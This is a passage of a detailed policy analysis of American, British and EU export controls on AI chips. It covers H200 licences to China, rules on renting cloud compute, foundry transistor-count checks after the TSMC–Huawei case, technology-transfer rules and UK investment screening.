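Exports of a chip to China and Macau are also capped at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The rule's introduction states the cap in units and its binding text states it in TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. The US total covers shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American users by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion, ten times the standard cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for Poland.

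An independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch. Testing should catch a seller who labels a faster chip as an H200, but it does not show how the customer will use the chip.

The remaining conditions deal with the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the physical security at the data centre. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who rents the chips. If the buyer plans to rent them to users in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places, or to companies based there, the exporter must give BIS the names of those users and companies. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give users unknown to BIS the weights of models trained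 on the chips.

These are the weakest conditions, because they depend on a company in China to monitor its own compliance and on American officials to detect a false answer from abroad. Under the rule, BIS may check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but an inspector would need Chinese cooperation to enter the data centre.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. A dealer with H200s in stock in London would still face a presumption of denial for a sale to Shanghai, as would Nvidia if it wanted to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt. A Chinese company can therefore have a better chance of getting H200s in China than in Germany. This is odd as a security measure, since German authorities could inspect the Frankfurt site, but it makes more sense given the tariff.

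### The 25% tariff

In early December 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The government then imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Chips that support the American technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing are exempt, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The tariff therefore applies to H200s that enter the United States on their way to China, but not to those bound for American data centres.

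The arrangement depends on the laboratory test, which has to take place in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would not otherwise need to pass through the United States. Because of the test, Nvidia must import them, pay the tariff and then export them.

The government had a legal reason to use an import tariff rather than charge directly for sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. A direct charge would have been open to legal challenge on both grounds. An import tariff is easier to defend, although a challenger could argue that it is an export tax in disguise.

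A 25% tariff applies to the value declared at import, so it does not necessarily raise 25% of the sales revenue. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price.

The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences. The payment does not reduce the military risk, so officials should refuse a licence for any chip they consider too dangerous to sell, regardless of the revenue.

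### From the H20 to the H200

In the quarter ending in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before BIS began to require a licence to export them to China. The company then wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments.

In August 2025 BIS reversed course and began to issue H20 licences, after Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks, and Chinese officials pressed companies there not to buy the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

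The H200 policy then made the H20 largely obsolete. An H200 has nearly seven times the TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth, so a Chinese company that can get one has little reason to buy an H20.

BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so Nvidia's accounts are the best public evidence of what has reached China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its latest quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s. The tariff on them would have been at most $600 million.

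Nvidia later stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, although the US government had not withdrawn its approval. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the decision to investors on 17 November 2026 and said the company had left these products out of its forecast, according to *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin.

The timing suggests political pressure but does not prove it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, had stepped down as chief executive five days earlier in what Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) calls a "China chip and spy scandal". He returned after 11 days and faced questions in Congress about export controls, according to Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026).

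### The case for selling and the case for refusing

Huang has long been the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. In May 2025 he called the American controls a failure and said they had pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. He also argues that Chinese sales help to pay for research, and has estimated the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion a year.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping back the best ones. Programmers who write for Nvidia chips use the company's CUDA software, and moving a large project to Huawei's chips takes months of work. Every Chinese company that stays with Nvidia also deprives Huawei of revenue and of a customer who would find faults in its products.

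John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, takes the opposite view. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That statement may not cover the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. But in 2025 Moolenaar also opposed sales of the much weaker H20, arguing that it would help China's military and its AI companies.

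In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argues that computing power is the main thing holding Chinese AI companies back. Nvidia and Anthropic both have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia profits from selling to Chinese AI companies and Anthropic competes with them.

Supporters of sales reply that refusing to sell cannot keep China without chips for long and will only speed up Huawei's progress. Opponents answer that the Chinese government wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does, so Chinese companies will use the H200s to catch up in AI while Huawei catches up in hardware.

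What happened to the H20 in 2025 supports the opponents on this point. Lutnick's plan works only if Chinese companies are free to choose Nvidia, but the Chinese government discouraged them from doing so as soon as the licences arrived. The government could let them buy H200s when domestic chips are scarce and stop them when supplies improve. Huawei would then get the customers after having had time to prepare to supply them.

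The revenue argument for selling to China is also weaker than it was. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or about 2%. Losing those sales would hardly affect the company's research budget. Huang could fairly reply that controls and Chinese resistance have kept the figure low, and that a more open market would bring in much more. But larger sales would also give Chinese AI companies far more computing power, which is what Moolenaar and Amodei want to prevent.

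## When renting computing power needs a licence

The debate over selling chips to China is about chips that a Chinese company would own. Until November 2026, a company in Shenzhen that needed an American licence to buy a single H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia without a licence.

### Why renting fell outside export law

Export law applies to goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents chips receives none of these. The customer uploads a program and data, the chips do the calculations, and the customer downloads the results.

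BIS accepted this reasoning in January 2009, when it advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It confirmed the position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Years later, the chip controls of October 2022 gave Chinese companies a strong reason to rent. Firms such as Singapore's Megaspeed, now under investigation, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

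Estimates of how much computing power China could access remotely vary widely. They are expressed in "H100-equivalents", the quantity of any chip that matches the computing power of one H100. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. It projects 2.8 million a year later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). BIS has given no figure of its own.

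The institute also estimates China's total available computing power, including domestic and smuggled chips, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). On these figures, which predate the new rule, renting would grow from about a fifth of the total to nearly a third.

Other estimates suggest how uncertain this is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 analysis, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The top figure would require Chinese customers to rent roughly everything that cloud companies have available. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply, including rented chips, at only about 2.7 million. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from the needs of Chinese AI companies and reached 2.8 million, but its author already knew the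 first ChinaTalk figure and admitted to a lot of guesswork.

### Section 744.24, step by step

BIS attached the new licence requirement to the chip rather than declaring that renting is an export. Under section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered product needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The covered products are chips and servers under 3A090 and 4A090, including servers with a ".z" classification, but not memory stacks sold separately.

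In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. A dealer who sells 2,000 H100s to a new company whose only announced tenant is Chinese could not claim ignorance. The licence requirement still applies if the Chinese customer gets access to the data centre indirectly, through a reseller.

The limit for significant compute is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster describes access by "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to each customer separately, a data centre could serve several Chinese tenants that are each just below it. A cautious operator would count all the tenants' computing power together.

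Data centres count as one site if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in London and 400 in Dublin provides about 6.3 million points at each site, but about 12.7 million if the sites are linked.

A data centre operator may buy chips to serve British banks and sign a Chinese tenant two years later. If the tenant's access exceeds the limit, the operator needs a licence at that point, even though no chip has moved. This also applies to an owner who took no part in the original purchase.

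Re-exporters cannot rely on the usual de minimis allowance for American parts in foreign products, so a covered American chip remains subject to the requirement even after a European manufacturer builds it into a larger system.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were providing this much computing power before the rule was published must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". BIS and the other departments can take 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applies in December may not have an answer in time.

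BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas a Chinese-owned company that wants to buy the same chips faces a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review leaves much to officials' judgement. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Commerce had resisted publishing the rule "to the bitter end". Commerce officials, who administer the licences, may be less enthusiastic about the rule than the Treasury and National Security Council officials who wrote it.

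### What the limit means in hardware

For the H100, the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer can therefore rent up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, which together draw roughly a megawatt. The table gives the equivalent figures for newer hardware, calculated from Nvidia's datasheets.

| Hardware | TPP | Most a customer can rent within the limit |
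|---|---|---|
| **H100 SXM** | 15,832 | 757 chips |
| **B200** | 36,000 | 333 chips |
| **GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips)** | 2,880,000 | 4 racks |
| **GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips)** | 4,320,000 | 2 racks |

The GB300's higher score comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic. Its dense 8-bit speed is about the same as the GB200's, so a customer who trains at 8 bits gets less usable computing power from GB300s than from GB200s before reaching the limit.

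The limit applies to peak speed regardless of rental time, so renting 757 H100s for a year stays within it, but renting 758 for a day exceeds it. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s could complete that training in about five months. The rule therefore allows a Chinese developer to train a model of that size on rented chips, but it obstructs renting the much larger clusters that leading developers now use. Even the lowest estimate of China's rented capacity, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is almost 900 times the limit.

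### Britain and the EU

British and EU law still have the gap that BIS has narrowed. Both define an electronic export as sending software or technology abroad, or making it available in electronic form to someone there. Under that definition, renting out a listed computer in London or Frankfurt is neither an export of the computer nor a transfer of technology, even if the customer is in China. The cloud company would need a licence only if it also supplied something else, such as controlled chip-design software for the customer to download.

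Both systems also restrict "technical assistance" for weapons of mass destruction, and their definitions include a catch-all for other technical services. An authority could argue that running a customer's missile simulation is such a service. But the rest of each definition refers to work such as repairs, assembly and testing, and data centre operators seldom know what their customers are calculating.

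The EU directly restricted renting computing power to Russia in October 2025, when a sanctions package banned the supply of high-performance computing services there. A general rule would require amending the dual-use regulation, because the Commission can update the control list by itself but cannot redefine an export. The November 2026 list update therefore could not have extended the controls to renting. The Commission's current review of the regulation would be the natural time to propose an amendment. Britain would also have to do more than add chips to its control list.

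### A London data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose a British-owned data centre in London rents H100s to the local design office of a carmaker based in Hangzhou. All the engineers work in London.

| Arrangement | British export licence | American licence |
|---|---|---|
| **The office rents 500 H100s** | Not needed | Not needed |
| **The data centre buys 1,000 H100s to rent to the office** | Not needed | Needed before the sale; case-by-case review |
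| **The data centre already owns 1,000 H100s and signs the office as a new tenant** | Not needed | Needed before the service starts; case-by-case review |
| **The office has rented 1,000 H100s since early 2026** | Not needed | Needed by 17 February 2027 |
| **The office buys one H100 from a London dealer** | Not needed | Needed; presumption of denial |

The table assumes that the data centre has no other Chinese-owned tenants and that the chips stay in Britain. The American answers depend on where the carmaker has its headquarters, so they would be the same if its engineers logged in from Hangzhou. The British answers would also be the same.

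The office can rent 500 chips without a licence but needs a licence to buy one. This is because a data centre keeps possession of the chips it rents out and can cut off a tenant, whereas a buyer can take the chip elsewhere.

If the data centre ignored section 744.24, British officials would have no reason to intervene under the UK's own export law. The main deterrent would be the risk of losing access to American chips.

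### Objections to the rule

Cloud companies may argue that BIS is regulating a service under a law about goods, software and technology. The licence requirement for changes of use is the most open to this challenge, because a data centre can need a licence just for signing a tenant. BIS can reply that its regulations already count a change in an item's end use as an in-country transfer. The 2018 export control law also makes a challenge difficult, since it exempts export rules from most ordinary court review. BIS relied on the same law to issue the rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

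BIS has a weaker legal case on older services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of these services "contestable", and operators had relied on BIS's own advice that the regulations did not cover providing cloud capacity.

A more immediate complaint is the disruption to cloud companies. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted heavier compliance requirements for operators in Southeast Asia. By early December, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman also cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Some of this disruption comes from the separate licence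 requirement for five added countries, which applies regardless of who the tenants are.

Supporters can answer that the limit does not affect small customers and that a business built on avoiding the chip controls was always at risk. Host governments have less control over how the rule affects them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter treatment under export law, so Malaysia could suffer for failing to enforce a US rule.

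Another objection is that Chinese customers will turn to Chinese chips. For now they have few to turn to. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships, ServerNews reports. The longer-term effect is harder to judge. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates America's lead in computing power over China in 2030 under two policies:

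| American policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese companies rent through large US cloud companies** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales** | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in either column. But if Jensen Huang is entirely right that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, slow growth under the loose policy should be compared with quick growth under the strict one, and the lead in 2030 is then five times under both. The strict policy would still produce a larger lead in 2027, about 12 times compared with 7 under the loose policy. The dispute is therefore about how much the controls speed up China's factories, and whether the next few years matter more than 2030. Rhodium's strict scenario combines three measures, so it does not isolate the effect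 of limiting rentals.

Operators also have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, as chip dealers already do. Renting 758 H100s, the limit, costs about $13 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, and an operator can reasonably investigate a customer of that size. Orders split between operators are harder to detect. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. The scattered chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, because they could not exchange data fast enough, but they could run finished models well. ChinaTalk argues for a "Know Your Customer" scheme covering all cloud providers. To catch split orders, such a scheme would have to let the government compare customers across providers.

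### The bill in Congress

Section 744.24 does not cover chips sold and used inside the United States, because they are not exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. American authorities can inspect those sites more easily than data centres in Johor.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend the export control law to remote access. BIS could then regulate the service directly instead of through the sale or use of the chip, which would largely resolve the objection about legal authority. The act would also be harder for a later administration to undo than a BIS rule.

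The bill had passed the House of Representatives but had not become law when the rule came out, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still described it as forthcoming legislation. If it is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it and pass it through the House again.

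## Sharing chip designs and ordering chips from a foundry

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough American accelerators can try to make its own. It needs a design and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Controls on designs and foundry orders matter especially to Britain, which makes few advanced chips but designs many. Design files are the most valuable exports of Arm, Imagination and Graphcore. Arm, in Cambridge, designs the processor cores in almost every smartphone. Imagination, in Hertfordshire, licenses graphics processor designs to other chip companies. Graphcore, in Bristol, designs AI accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

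### From a licensed core to a wafer

| Transaction | What changes hands | UK and EU technology controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Design licence** | Code describing a processor core or other block, from a company such as Arm to a chip designer | Apply if the code contains technology required for a listed chip |
| **Process design kit** | A foundry's design rules and transistor models, for use in the designer's software | Do not apply |
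| **Finished layout** | The exact shapes on every layer of the chip, from the designer to the foundry | Apply if the chip is listed |
| **Wafer order** | Silicon discs carrying the finished chips, usually from the foundry to a packaging company | Do not apply, but US rules cover the chips |

The layout requires the most paperwork for a British designer, because sending it to a foundry abroad is an export. Neither Britain's main open general licence nor the EU's EU001 covers Taiwan. A Bristol company whose accelerator has a TPP of 8,000 would need an individual licence to send the layout to TSMC there, unless another open licence covers the export. It could send the layout to Samsung in South Korea or Intel in the United States under the British open general licence. A company in Munich could use EU001 for Intel but not for Samsung's Korean factories.

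A process design kit describes what a foundry can make without revealing how. Foundries give these kits to all their customers, so requiring a licence for each kit would create a great deal of work and protect little.

### Which technology needs a licence

The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines "development" as every stage before production, including design research, prototypes and layouts. "Production" covers the stages from product engineering to testing. Technology is "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. For an accelerator with a TPP of 8,000, the required technology would include the design of the matrix circuits and probably of the network that feeds them data, but not the design of an ordinary USB port. A designer who cannot separate the controlled parts of a design file from the rest has to treat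 the whole file as controlled.

Graphcore's Bow processor, Britain's best-known AI chip, performs 350 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 5,600. That falls between the American and British thresholds, so in late 2025 the chip was on the American control list but not the British one. Graphcore closed most of its Chinese business in November 2023 and blamed the American rules.

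Another control, the British and EU entry 3E505, has no speed threshold. It covers technology for developing or producing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, whether the chips go into a supercomputer or a phone. In most advanced chips of the past decade, the gate that switches a transistor on and off touches the channel on three sides. In the newest generation, including TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage and allows smaller transistors.

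The UK Government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* contains the wording that preceded 3E505 in Britain. That wording expressly included "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step, but excluded process design kits and technology for maintaining factory tools. A recipe for depositing a gate is clearly controlled. The layout of a 2-nanometre phone chip is a harder case, because most of it determines what the chip does and has little to do with how its transistors work. A British designer using a 2-nanometre process should ask the Export Control Joint Unit before sending the layout to Taiwan.

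A competitor can also recover a design from a finished chip by stripping away its layers one at a time and photographing each under an electron microscope. The same British amendments covered microscopes precise enough for this work and software that turns the pictures into a layout.

Technology controls do not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. "Public domain" means available without restrictions on passing it on, so an engineer can email a published paper on accelerator design even if the journal charges for access. The information must already be public, so a company that posts a controlled layout online may be exporting it by doing so.

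Basic research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. A university physicist's measurements of how electrons behave in a silicon nanosheet probably qualify. If a foundry then pays the same laboratory to improve the yield of its nanosheet transistors, the work has a practical aim and the exemption no longer applies, even if the researchers and equipment are the same.

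### Emails, shared drives and visitors

Suppose an engineer in Cambridge saves a controlled layout to a company drive that colleagues in Shanghai can open. Under British and EU law, making the file available to them is an export even if nobody sends it. The company can avoid this by limiting access to the folder, and it should keep records of who opens the file in case officials ask.

The ordinary export control does not apply if a Chinese engineer comes to Cambridge and studies the layout on a screen, because the technology has not left the country. It does apply if the engineer takes a copy home or logs in from Shanghai. Britain separately controls transfers within the country when the provider knows that the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad. EU rules on technical assistance can also cover help given to a temporary visitor, but only for weapons programmes and certain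 military uses.

Under the American "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Green card holders are exempt. A similar rule applies abroad, so a British company that shows controlled American technology to a Chinese employee in the UK may need an American licence, even though British law requires none.

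Exemptions limit how much the deemed export rule affects AI chip design. BIS exempted its AI chip controls from the rule when it introduced them in October 2022, although other controls on the same technology can still apply. When it added a control on gate-all-around technology in September 2024, it let companies keep sharing that technology with foreign staff they already employed, on certain conditions.

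Supporters of the American approach can point out that customs officers cannot detect the knowledge engineers take home in their heads. The drawback is that the rule treats people according to their nationality, and chip companies recruit worldwide. The British gap probably matters more for manufacturing than for design, because an experienced engineer could remember the few settings that made a difficult process step work, but nobody can memorise a layout with billions of transistors. Britain partly fills the gap by vetting many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they receive a visa, but the scheme is aimed mainly at universities.

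### Arm's fastest cores

Arm's best-known export problem involved ordinary server processors. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful Neoverse V designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because Arm had concluded that Britain and the United States would refuse export licences. Alibaba could still license less powerful Neoverse cores.

The obstacle was a control on technology for high-performance computers, which Wassenaar members had agreed long before the 500 series. Arm needed American as well as British approval partly because it does some of its design work in Texas. Technology controls can limit a British company's sales without any public refusal, as happened here when Arm made its own assessment.

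### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 because of American controls. But in October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die, came under suspicion. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

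The quantities were large. In March 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and Huawei had them all. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, joins two such dies in one package, so two million would be enough for a million accelerators. Each performs about 780 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, a TPP of about 12,480:

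1,000,000 × 12,480 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 788,000 H100s

This is an upper limit, because some packages fail during assembly. CSIS's industry sources estimate that about 75% succeed, which would reduce the total to about 590,000. Even so, a single deception at a foundry may have supplied more computing power than many smuggling operations combined.

In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

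### The foundry rule of January 2025

TSMC had to rely heavily on its customer's description of the chip. BIS (2025) explains that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that judging performance from the file is difficult anyway. A customer could also order a modest-looking die and have another company package several together. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it found that smaller chips could also exceed the limits in 3A090.

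BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. As the law firm WSGR explains, foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it uses the "16/14 nanometer node" or anything newer, or has non-planar transistors. They must also presume that it is meant for data centres, which blocks the carve-out for consumer chips. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

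- The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has vetted and listed it, or "authorised", a temporary status for companies in friendly countries.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit.
- An approved packaging company confirms the count instead.

The limit is 30 billion transistors per package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule's introduction gives no figure for 2028.

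A foundry does not count the transistors in the design. It multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million, so the largest die below the limit is:

30,000 million ÷ 91 million ≈ 330 square millimetres

This method catches chips that a count of the actual transistors would miss. Google's TPU v4, made at 7 nanometres, has only 22 billion transistors but a TPP of 4,400. If its die is close to Google's stated upper bound of 600 square millimetres, the foundry's method gives a count of about 55 billion. But a large chip for a telescope or a network switch also fails the test, even if it does hardly any matrix arithmetic.

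BIS expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year, because most foundry customers come from countries whose designers could be authorised. It also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a member of Congress called in August 2026 for enforcement of a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' customer checks, apparently this one.

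### What changed in November 2026

The rule of 19 November closed both transistor-count routes to many designers. According to the South Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a designer can no longer use them if it is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five countries, such as Singapore, that the rule added to the licence list. Smaller designers without approved status had relied on these routes. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay below the limit.

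The change affects far more than AI chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nanometres, has about 19 billion transistors. Under the 2025 rule, a chip with that many transistors could pass on the transistor count alone. Chinese designers can no longer rely on the count, however small the chip. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, lists smartphone, television and car chips among the products at risk.

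TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chip needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Some Chinese AI chip companies used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

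The Sophgo case is a good argument for this severity, since a designer willing to lie about its customer would also lie about its chip. But the foundry or an approved packager supplied the transistor count, not the designer, so BIS has also given up its more reliable check for chips that really are small. Chinese phone companies may now take their orders to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Those orders would give SMIC more revenue and experience, though for a time they would also compete with Huawei's accelerators for SMIC's limited advanced capacity.

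### A British start-up at TSMC

The effect on a British or European start-up depends mainly on who owns it. The table shows this effect under the 2025 conditions for approved and authorised designers and the November changes.

| Designer | Approved or authorised status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| **Bristol company with British owners** | Possible | Accepted |
| **Bristol company with a parent in Abu Dhabi** | Possible | Not accepted |
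| **Bristol company with a parent in Shenzhen** | Not possible | Not accepted |
| **Singaporean company with local owners** | Approved status only | Not accepted |

A start-up that sells itself to a Gulf or Singaporean group can therefore lose a way to have its own chips made, while a minority investment from the same group should not have this effect. The Straits Times reports that TSMC now examines customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe. A young company with many investors can expect to spend time answering questions about them. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has also put shipments to some non-Chinese designers on hold during its review.

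A start-up that fails to overcome the presumption may still not need a licence. If TSMC ships the finished chips to a British-owned company in Britain, it should not need one, just as for H100s. The licence requirement applies when the dies go to a packaging plant in Malaysia or the finished chips go to a customer in Dubai. A licence exception for manufacturing, which Morrison Foerster says the November rule left in place, can cover the shipment to Malaysia. Under the 2025 conditions, however, it covers 3A090.a chips only if their designer is approved or authorised.

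Most British and EU designers have so far had authorised status without applying for it. They only had to give the foundry information about their company and products, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The BIS vetting form includes checks for signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying.

That arrangement will end after 31 December 2026, the new deadline for approved-status applications, which BIS (2026) moved from April. From then on, a designer can be authorised only if it has applied, and this status expires 180 days after the application, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A start-up that applies on 31 December would be covered until 29 June 2027.

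The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Infineon, NXP and Nokia from the EU, but no company with its headquarters in Britain, such as Arm, Imagination or Graphcore. Approval may be harder for a start-up than for an established company, because officials considered each company's history of buying advanced chips and complying with export controls when they chose those names, and a new company has no such history. A start-up can still apply if it has "credible plans" to design chips, and a refusal does not stop it from applying for ordinary licences. If BIS has not decided within the 180 days, the start-up has to rely on the transistor count, which would rule out a 7-nanometre chip with HBM and more than about 330 square millimetres of silicon.

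## When buying into a chip company needs approval

Since January 2022, anyone buying more than a quarter of a British chip designer has had to notify the government and wait for clearance. A Bristol chip start-up that sells itself to a Gulf group therefore needs approval for the sale, and it can also lose one of its ways of getting chips made by TSMC.

Investment screening considers who will own a chip company, which export licensing can miss because officials assess one transfer at a time. If the company is in Bristol, for example, export controls seldom stop a foreign owner's engineers from visiting and studying a controlled chip layout. Control lists also leave out much of what the company knows, such as why an earlier design failed or what each customer wants next year. The owner also decides what the engineers work on and whom the company supplies. It could close the Bristol office and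 offer the best staff jobs abroad, or secretly add a weakness to a product that British power stations use.

### Is the company in a sensitive sector?

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires notification only if the target works in one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy and does that work in the UK. The regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), define these areas, and three of the definitions matter most for AI chips.

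| Sector | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **Computing hardware** | Owning, creating, supplying or exploiting intellectual property for processors or memory chips; fabricating or packaging them; managing their built-in security functions |
| **Advanced materials** | Among many other things, chip design, fabrication and packaging, compound semiconductors, and computers with unconventional architectures, such as brain-inspired ones |
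| **Artificial intelligence** | Researching AI, or developing products that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; cyber security |

The computing hardware definition includes graphics processors, FPGAs and "a specialist processor for artificial intelligence applications", with no performance threshold. A buyer of Graphcore had to notify the government even though Graphcore's Bow processor fell just short of the threshold in the British export list of late 2025. A buyer of a company that designs microcontrollers for washing machines would also have to notify.

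An accelerator designer usually also meets the advanced materials definition, because that definition covers "chip and device design". It may not meet the AI definition, which covers only some uses of AI. That definition includes a company that trains software to recognise faces, but not one that trains a customer service chatbot.

A company that buys Nvidia chips and builds them into servers does not design processors, and the computing hardware definition excludes assembling chips into circuit boards. But the company may still fall in the military and dual-use sector, which covers companies that develop or produce items on the export control lists.

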